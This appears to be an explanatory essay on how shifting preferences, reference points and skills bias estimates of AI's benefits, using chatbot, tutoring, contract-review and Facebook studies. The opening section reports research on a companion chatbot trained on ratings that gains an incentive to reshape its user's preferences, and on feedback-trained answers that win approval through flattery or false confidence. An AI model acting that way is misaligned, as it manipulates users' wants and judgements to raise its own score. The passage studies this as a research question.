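
The first line uses her initial preferences, the second uses her preferences at each moment, and the third uses her final preferences.

In an invented example, a man moves to a new town and could spend his free evenings either singing in a choir or talking to a companion chatbot. Over a year, only the chatbot would change what he enjoys.

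| His rating, out of 10 | An evening at the choir | An evening with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| With the preferences he arrives with | 6 | 4 |
| With his preferences after a year of the chatbot | 3 | 7 |

Counting one typical evening for each year, his scores over three years are:

| Judged by | Choir | Chatbot | Verdict on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier preferences | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | worse |
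| Current preferences | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 4 + 7 + 7 = 18 | no different |
| Later preferences | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 | better |

The facts of his life are the same in every row. If asked at the end of the third year, he would say the chatbot had been good for him, though he would have been dismayed to hear this when he first moved to the town.

Suppose a company trains the chatbot to maximise the total of the ratings he gives at the time. Over two years, the chatbot scores 4 + 7 = 11 and the choir scores 12, so the chatbot has no incentive to change his preferences. Over four years, the chatbot scores 25 and the choir 24, so it does. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under fairly weak conditions, if a person would give higher average ratings once an AI had changed their preferences, a system that maximises their current ratings over a long enough period will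 have an incentive to change those preferences. Shortening the period does not fully solve the problem, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets attention right away even though it erodes trust later.

Judging an AI by a person's later preferences gives it even more freedom, because the person's original objections no longer count. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge an answer after reading it. An answer that wins them over by flattery or false confidence can score as well as one that helps them.

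Judging by earlier preferences can trap people, though it may seem safest. If someone arrives in town convinced that nobody will ever like him, his chatbot would keep agreeing with him. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that follows his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him at it, although he would hate the life once he had it.

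Another possibility is to use the preferences he would have had without the AI, which applies the counterfactual to a person's wants instead of his circumstances. This allows for ordinary changes of mind, but it gives an AI no credit for helping someone want better things than he would have alone, as a good therapist might. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims for an AI. Each either can lead to influence that people might reasonably reject or is so cautious that the AI may do nothing.

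The most cautious of the eight requires that an AI leave a person at least as well off as he would be without it, by every set of preferences he could come to have. The companion chatbot fails if he would otherwise be at the choir, because by his earlier preferences it scores 12 and the choir scores 18. A chatbot that only helped him learn his part might pass, since it could make choir evenings better by either set of preferences. The nightly companion would also pass if the town had no choir and he would otherwise sit at home, because he would rate an evening at home 2 by either set. Whether the same chatbot is acceptable therefore depends on what he would do without it.

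The model assigns each version of a person a single rating for each experience, which the UK trial suggests is too simple. After a month with a warm chatbot, people enjoyed it less than at first but wanted more AI companionship. Judging by their later preferences would mean choosing whether to count their enjoyment or their desire for more.

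## What the cases share and which study designs resist drift

A companion chatbot can change what its user wants, how she answers a questionnaire and whom she could phone instead. In most of the other cases, fewer things changed at once. The table separates changes in whoever is judging from changes in the state without AI that they use for comparison. Drift "flattered" AI if it made AI look more beneficial than it was.

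| Case | What moved | Where | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishers' memories | What each generation took as a normal stock | Comparison | Hid a loss of fish; with AI, could hide gains or losses |
| Chatbot ratings | Voters' standard for an acceptable answer | Judge | Hid AI's improvement |
| Sums people want for giving up AI | Users' reference points, and perhaps how well they would manage without AI | Both | Flattered AI |
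| Programming trials | Which developers and tasks remained in the unaided group | Comparison | Mostly hid AI's benefits |
| Colonoscopy | Doctors' unaided detection rate | Comparison | Flattered AI |
| Working hours | How much work people expected of themselves and each other | Both | Hid the gain in output |
| Life satisfaction | Perhaps people's reference points, perhaps the meaning of the scale | Judge | Could hide gains or losses |
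| Companion chatbots | Users' wants, and perhaps their other relationships | Both | Probably flattered the chatbots |

People who have grown used to AI tend to give it too little credit when asked whether things have improved, and too much when asked how they would cope without it. The programming trials are an exception because the developers who expected to cope worst without AI kept themselves or their tasks out.

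The evidence for drift is also much stronger in some cases than in others. For chatbot ratings, it rests on more than a million votes. In the Polish clinics, a change in the patients could explain part of the fall. For life satisfaction, nobody can yet tell how much drift there has been.

### One rollout and four results

Suppose a company gives its contract reviewers an AI system that flags unusual clauses. Outside examiners score the reviewers out of 100 on the problems they find in a standard set of contracts. The average is 60 before the rollout and 66 with AI a year later. When the company switches the system off for a day that year, the same reviewers score 55. A new cohort, who trained with the system from the start, score 66 with it and 50 without it. The reviewers' reference point has risen from 60 to 66.

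| Study | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 66 − 60 | +6 | How much better are the reviews than before the rollout? |
| Switch-off test | 66 − 55 | +11 | How much worse would the reviews be if the system failed tomorrow? |
| Switch-off test, new cohort | 66 − 50 | +16 | How much do the newest reviewers rely on the system? |
| Satisfaction question | 66 − 66 | about 0 | Do the reviewers still feel a gain? |

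All four results are correct. The 11 is the 6 points the reviewers gained plus the 5 they have lost from their unaided score. If the company ran a switch-off test on the day of the rollout, again a year later, and again once the new cohort had replaced everyone else, it would report benefits of 6, 11 and 16, even though the quality of the reviews would have been 66 each time.

A company deciding whether to renew its licence needs the 11-point figure. A company deciding whether to adopt the system needs to know how much adoption adds, and even the 6-point figure may be wrong for that. Suppose clients began sending clearer contracts that year, so reviewers at a similar company without AI improved from 60 to 62. In that case, AI added only 4 points. The 62 is the counterfactual, which the company using AI can't observe in its own offices.

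The unaided scores also need careful interpretation. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026) describes a small pilot with Korean undergraduates, in which participants felt anxious and uncertain when they had less AI help. In the group without AI, students' confidence in their writing varied a lot with how much they normally used AI. The pilot was too small to settle much, but it suggests that a score of 55 on the first day without AI could partly reflect the shock of losing it. Testing the reviewers again after a month would help separate that shock from any loss of skill.

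Frozen anchors and vignettes help researchers detect changes in the judges, and time diaries reduce the need for judgement, but none of them can supply the missing 62. Four other designs deal mainly with the comparison.

| Design | Drift it resists | Drift it does not resist | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from before the rollout | Forgetting, generational drift and the loss of unaided skill | Scale drift in recorded ratings; other changes since the rollout | Someone must measure the right things in time |
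| Staggered rollout | Changes that affect everyone at the same time | Anything that happens after the last group gets the tool | Some groups wait |
| A long-running group without the tool | Loss of unaided skill among users | Reference drift; changes in the world that both groups share | Some people go without for years |
| Random choice of whole schools or towns | Side effects on people who do not use the tool | Reference drift and scale drift; changes across a whole country | Far more people must take part |

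### Records from before the rollout

Besides the 60, the company needs to know how new recruits scored before AI. If first-year reviewers had always scored about 50, the newcomers' low unaided score would come from inexperience, and AI would have done them no harm.

Google's trial of AI tutoring in Sierra Leone shows how to make such records carefully. According to Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the maths tests for the beginning and end of the trial and calculated the scores without knowing which pupils had used AI. The two tests were unlikely to be equally hard, so its staff used *item response theory*, which estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. In the simplest version of the method:

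chance of a right answer = Λ(ability − difficulty)

Λ is the same S-shaped curve that economists fit to yes-or-no offers of money. A pupil whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and a 27% chance on a question one unit harder. If she gets half the questions right in September and half right in December on a test one unit harder, her ability has risen by one unit, though her marks are the same. Examiners usually know that the second test is harder because some questions appear in both, so this method often relies on anchors as well.

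Researchers can quickly lose the chance to record a clean baseline. In a Tennessee trial of an AI tutor, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), some pupils practised a little on the tutoring platform before the first baseline test, while schools were still setting up their groups. Oreopoulos and Low point out that this would make the gains look slightly smaller, so it does little to weaken their conclusions.

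Keeping records costs little compared with running a trial, but it is hard to decide what to record before anyone knows what will change. An office that tested only how many problems its reviewers found could not later tell whether they had become worse at explaining a clause to a client. Most offices recorded nothing before chatbots arrived, but many have not yet handed whole tasks to AI agents and could still test how well their staff do those tasks. That baseline would already include the effects of chatbots, so later comparisons with it would measure only what the agents changed.

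### Staggered rollout

If the similar company installs the same system a year later, researchers can use its year of waiting:

effect of AI = (66 − 60) − (62 − 60) = +4

This is difference-in-differences again, and here it removes the effect of the clearer contracts. It assumes that the two companies' scores would have risen by the same amount without AI, an assumption economists call *parallel trends*.

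Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, applied the method to Facebook, which opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then at other American colleges in stages, before opening to the public in September 2006. They put together the opening dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed the latest colleges to join. They also obtained more than 430,000 answers to a student health survey whose content had stayed the same from 2000 to 2008. In outline, they estimated:

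poor mental health = college effect + survey-date effect + β × (Facebook open at the college)

The college effect accounts for lasting differences between colleges, and the survey-date effect for changes that affected students everywhere. The remaining term, β, is the effect of Facebook's arrival. It was 0.085 standard deviations (standard error 0.033) on an index of symptoms, diagnoses and treatment, about 22% of the estimated effect of losing a job. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this corresponds to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%.

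Most of the index consists of students' own reports, so scale drift could explain the result if Facebook had made people readier to admit to distress. Braghieri and colleagues checked for this and found no change in the share of students who skipped the mental health questions, or in reports of other things that people tend to hide, such as using illegal drugs or having been sexually assaulted. Among the students most at risk of mental illness, more took antidepressants or had therapy. That is good evidence against a change in reporting alone, although students who felt less ashamed might also have been readier to seek treatment.

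A staggered rollout provides a comparison group only until everyone has access. Most American colleges had Facebook by the end of 2005, so Braghieri and colleagues could reliably compare colleges for only two survey periods after it arrived. Researchers can then compare late adopters with early ones, but this goes wrong if the effect changes over time. Suppose scores would have stayed at 60 without AI, and AI adds 6 points in its first year but only 3 in its second, because skills fade. In the second year, early adopters fall from 66 to 63 while late adopters, who have just started, rise from 60 to 66. The comparison then gives an effect of 9 points, when the late adopters gained only 6.

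| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, with AI from year 1 | 60 | 66 | 63 |
| Company B, with AI from year 2 | 60 | 60 | 66 |

In year 1, A's change minus B's is 6 − 0 = 6, which is right. In year 2, B's change minus A's is 6 − (−3) = 9, which is too high because A's lost skill counts as a benefit to B. This is comparison drift, which the design was supposed to prevent. Facebook's harm seemed to grow over time, so the same error would have made it look smaller. Braghieri and colleagues still found harm when they repeated their analysis with newer methods that leave out comparisons like the one in year 2.

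"Social Media and Mental Health" also compares students at the same college on the same date. In early 2006, for example, a first-year student at Harvard had lived with Facebook for one semester and a final-year student for more than three. Five semesters of exposure raised the chance of a recent depression diagnosis by about 32%. This comparison doesn't depend on different colleges following parallel trends.

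The study's weak point is the order in which Facebook reached colleges. In a critique, *thefacebook and mental health trends*, Eckles (2023) notes that Facebook's founders started with elite universities and, as he understands it, hurried to places where a rival might start. Students in the first group of colleges already had worse mental health than those in the last, by about as much as the estimated effect of Facebook. Much of the evidence therefore comes from comparing places like Harvard and Duke with community colleges. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 (standard error 0.040), which is compatible with both the original 0.085 and no effect. Braghieri and colleagues replied to a draft of the critique that the first group had the longest exposure and more students at risk, so leaving it out could lower the estimate even if they were right. Eckles still considers this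 approach more promising than most research on social media. It seems reasonable to treat the harm as likely but its size as uncertain.

Choosing the order by lottery would have removed this objection. It is too late to do this for chatbots in general, because ChatGPT became available in most countries at once, but hospitals and school districts often install particular systems one site at a time. If they can't install a system everywhere at once, some sites have to wait anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to choose which ones.

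### Groups that stay without the tool

A rollout that reaches everyone within a year can't show what happens over five years. Internet companies have experience with longer comparisons. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Experiments at these companies typically last from three days to three months, but the effects sometimes change later. Facebook once removed some rules against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. Those users were more active than the others after a month but less active after two years.

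Most of the specialists thought such reversals were rare. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. But two months is a short time for a skill to fade, and these companies mostly measure how much people use a service, which is a poor guide to whether it benefits them. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment.

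One such experiment has run on Facebook since 2013. The company keeps a random 0.5% of users free of ads in their news feed and continues to assign new users to both groups, so the ad-free group does not shrink as people leave. In 2022, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues offered 53,083 users in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to deactivate Facebook for a month, with real payments for a few (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2025). The median price users required to deactivate was $31.95 among those without ads and $31.04 among those with them. The study was large enough to detect a difference of $3.18 most of the time.

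A before-and-after study could not have isolated the effect of the ads, because so much else about Facebook changed in those nine years. But people who have seen ads for years may have stopped noticing them, and this study could not detect an annoyance that had worn off. The ad-free users also live in an economy where everyone else sees ads. Removing ads for everyone would change products, prices and Facebook itself, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. Five of the seven authors work or have worked for Meta, Facebook's parent company, and no ethics board reviewed the study.

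Few people would object to going without ads, but going without AI may lower a group's marks or pay or harm its health, so its members will be tempted to use AI anyway. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of the people in its group without AI had used it. If AI adds 6 points and everyone in the AI group uses it, that much cheating shrinks the measured gain to 5.2 points. The share who cheat would probably grow over several years. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people who know they lack AI may also lose heart, which makes AI look better than it is, or work harder to prove a point, which makes it look worse.

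Whether it is fair to withhold a useful tool depends partly on how sure anyone is that it is useful. Doctors generally accept that a trial may withhold a treatment while experts are unsure whether it helps, and that the trial may stop early once the benefit is clear. That rule suits AI less well than it suits a drug that works within weeks, because an AI tool may help at once and erode skills over years. A committee that ended the trial at the first clear benefit would miss the loss of skills. Results from the Facebook users with fewer rules against clickbait would have been misleading after one month.

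The control group can at least be small. A rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is:

16 × (standard deviation of scores ÷ difference to detect)²

If the reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 and researchers want to detect a difference of 4 points, they need 16 × (10/4)² = 100 people in each group. A large company could ask for volunteers, pay them, promise them access to the system later and let them leave whenever they like. The drawback of letting people leave freely is that those who miss AI most will go first, as METR found with its programmers. The group without AI is also useful to the company, because its members can take over when the system fails.

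In some trials everyone gets the tool. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 government boarding schools in India that all had Khan Academy, a website for practising maths and other subjects. They tested whether more structured support for using it raised learning. This design can show how to use a tool well, but not whether the pupils would have learned as much without it.

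### Whole schools and towns

People who don't use a tool can still gain or lose from it. Suppose every bakery in a town starts with an income of 60 units, and half of them get a chatbot that answers customers within a minute. Their income rises to 66, but part of the gain comes from the other bakeries, whose income falls to 57.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bakers with and without the chatbot in the same town | 66 − 57 | +9 |
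| Bakers with the chatbot, before and after | 66 − 60 | +6 |
| The whole town and a similar town without the chatbot | 61.5 − 60 | +1.5 |

A trial that assigned the chatbot to individual bakers would report the 9, because it would count the other bakers' loss as part of the benefit. To find the 1.5, researchers have to choose whole towns at random to get the chatbot and survey everyone in them, users or not. They can learn more by giving the chatbot to 20% of bakers in some towns and 80% in others, then comparing the bakers without it between the two groups of towns.

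Facebook's spread across the colleges was an unplanned experiment of this kind. The health survey did not record who had an account, so the estimate of 0.085 standard deviations is an average over all students. About 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile by September 2005. If the harm had fallen entirely on the other 15%, it would have had to be about 0.57 standard deviations each, which Braghieri and colleagues consider implausible. The estimated effect on severe depression, 0.07, was also close to the 0.09 for feeling depressed in Allcott's experiment, which paid individuals to leave Facebook. Most of the effect on depression may therefore be on the users themselves, but that need not hold for AI or for other outcomes. Students in the TikTok study, for example, wanted payment to leave by themselves but would have paid for everyone to leave together.

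The main drawback is size. People in one town resemble each other, so 100 people from one place provide much less information than 100 people from 100 places. Researchers therefore multiply the number of people they need by:

1 + (m − 1) × c

where m is the number of people they measure in each place and c is the share of the variation in scores that lies between places. With 100 people per town and c at 0.1, the multiplier is 10.9. The trial that needed 100 people in each group now needs about 1,090, spread over 11 towns with the tool and 11 without.

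This is why the Sierra Leone trial randomised classrooms instead of schools. Many teachers taught both kinds of class, so what they learned from the AI lessons could have leaked into the ordinary ones. Google and its partners put a monitor in each of the 12 schools. The monitors recorded only two leaks, and in both a pupil from an ordinary class sat in on part of an AI lesson. Google argues that any leak would only make the gain look smaller. That is true of shared knowledge, but pupils who saw the class next door get tablets might have been disappointed and tried less hard, which would make the gain look too large.

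Even a trial that compares whole towns misses effects that cross their borders, such as customers nationwide coming to expect faster answers. Researchers also can't keep a free chatbot out of a town, so the design suits tools that a school board, hospital or employer has to buy.

### What the control group does instead

Even a randomised trial measures AI only against whatever the other group does in the meantime. In a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, half of the classes used Google's Gemini for half of their maths lessons over eight weeks, with pupils working in pairs, while the other classes had their usual lessons. The Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more (95% interval 0.027 to 0.488), which Google equates with more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries. All the teachers attended the same training, so training does not explain the gap. But the trial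 cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of the devices, pair work and planned lesson structure that came with it. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, which may also have made the usual lessons easier to improve on.

Oreopoulos and Low ran their two-year trial in the remedial maths sessions of 18 Tennessee middle schools. In some grades, pupils practised on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints instead of answers. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools already included practice software without an AI tutor. The gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, far smaller than in Sierra Leone. The two results can't be used to rank the tutors, because the Sierra Leone trial compared AI with ordinary lessons, while the Tennessee trial compared it largely with other software.

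Neither trial had a group that used the same software without its AI. Oreopoulos and Low instead used research from other schools on Khan Academy before it had the tutor. In that research, an hour of practice raised scores by 0.0047 standard deviations on average, and by 0.0086 in the classrooms that used the time best. Pupils in Tennessee practised for 10.8 hours in the second year, so without AI they might have gained between 0.05 and 0.09 standard deviations. They gained 0.084. The tutor may have added a little or nothing, and the estimate is too imprecise to show which. It had few chances to help because the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the sessions in which she made a mistake.

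Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, prefers a third figure, 0.14, which he calls "the number I want to anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It is the estimated gain for a pupil who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year. Oreopoulos and Low calculated it by dividing 0.084 by about 0.6, the share of time that pupils in the programme spent in the sessions. The estimate would be too high if pupils who left kept some of the benefit. A head teacher deciding whether to buy the programme should expect a gain closer to 0.08, because some pupils will leave. None of these figures is the effect of the AI tutor alone.

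The control group also changed during the trial. Pupils left the sessions once their maths was good enough, so a programme that worked would lose its best pupils. Oreopoulos and Low therefore kept everyone in the analysis after they left. Among pupils still in the sessions, those with the AI tutor had started from lower scores than the others, so comparing only these pupils would have made the programme look worse. Because the researchers had randomised by grade, pupils changed groups as they moved up the school. A quarter of the second year's control pupils had used the programme the year before.

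A trial with three groups, one with usual lessons, one with the software and one with the software and its tutor, would separate these effects, though it would need many more schools. It would also have to describe the usual lessons exactly, because by 2030 they may include an AI tutor. A new trial of Khanmigo could then find no gain over them, even if pupils were learning as much from it as they did in 2026.
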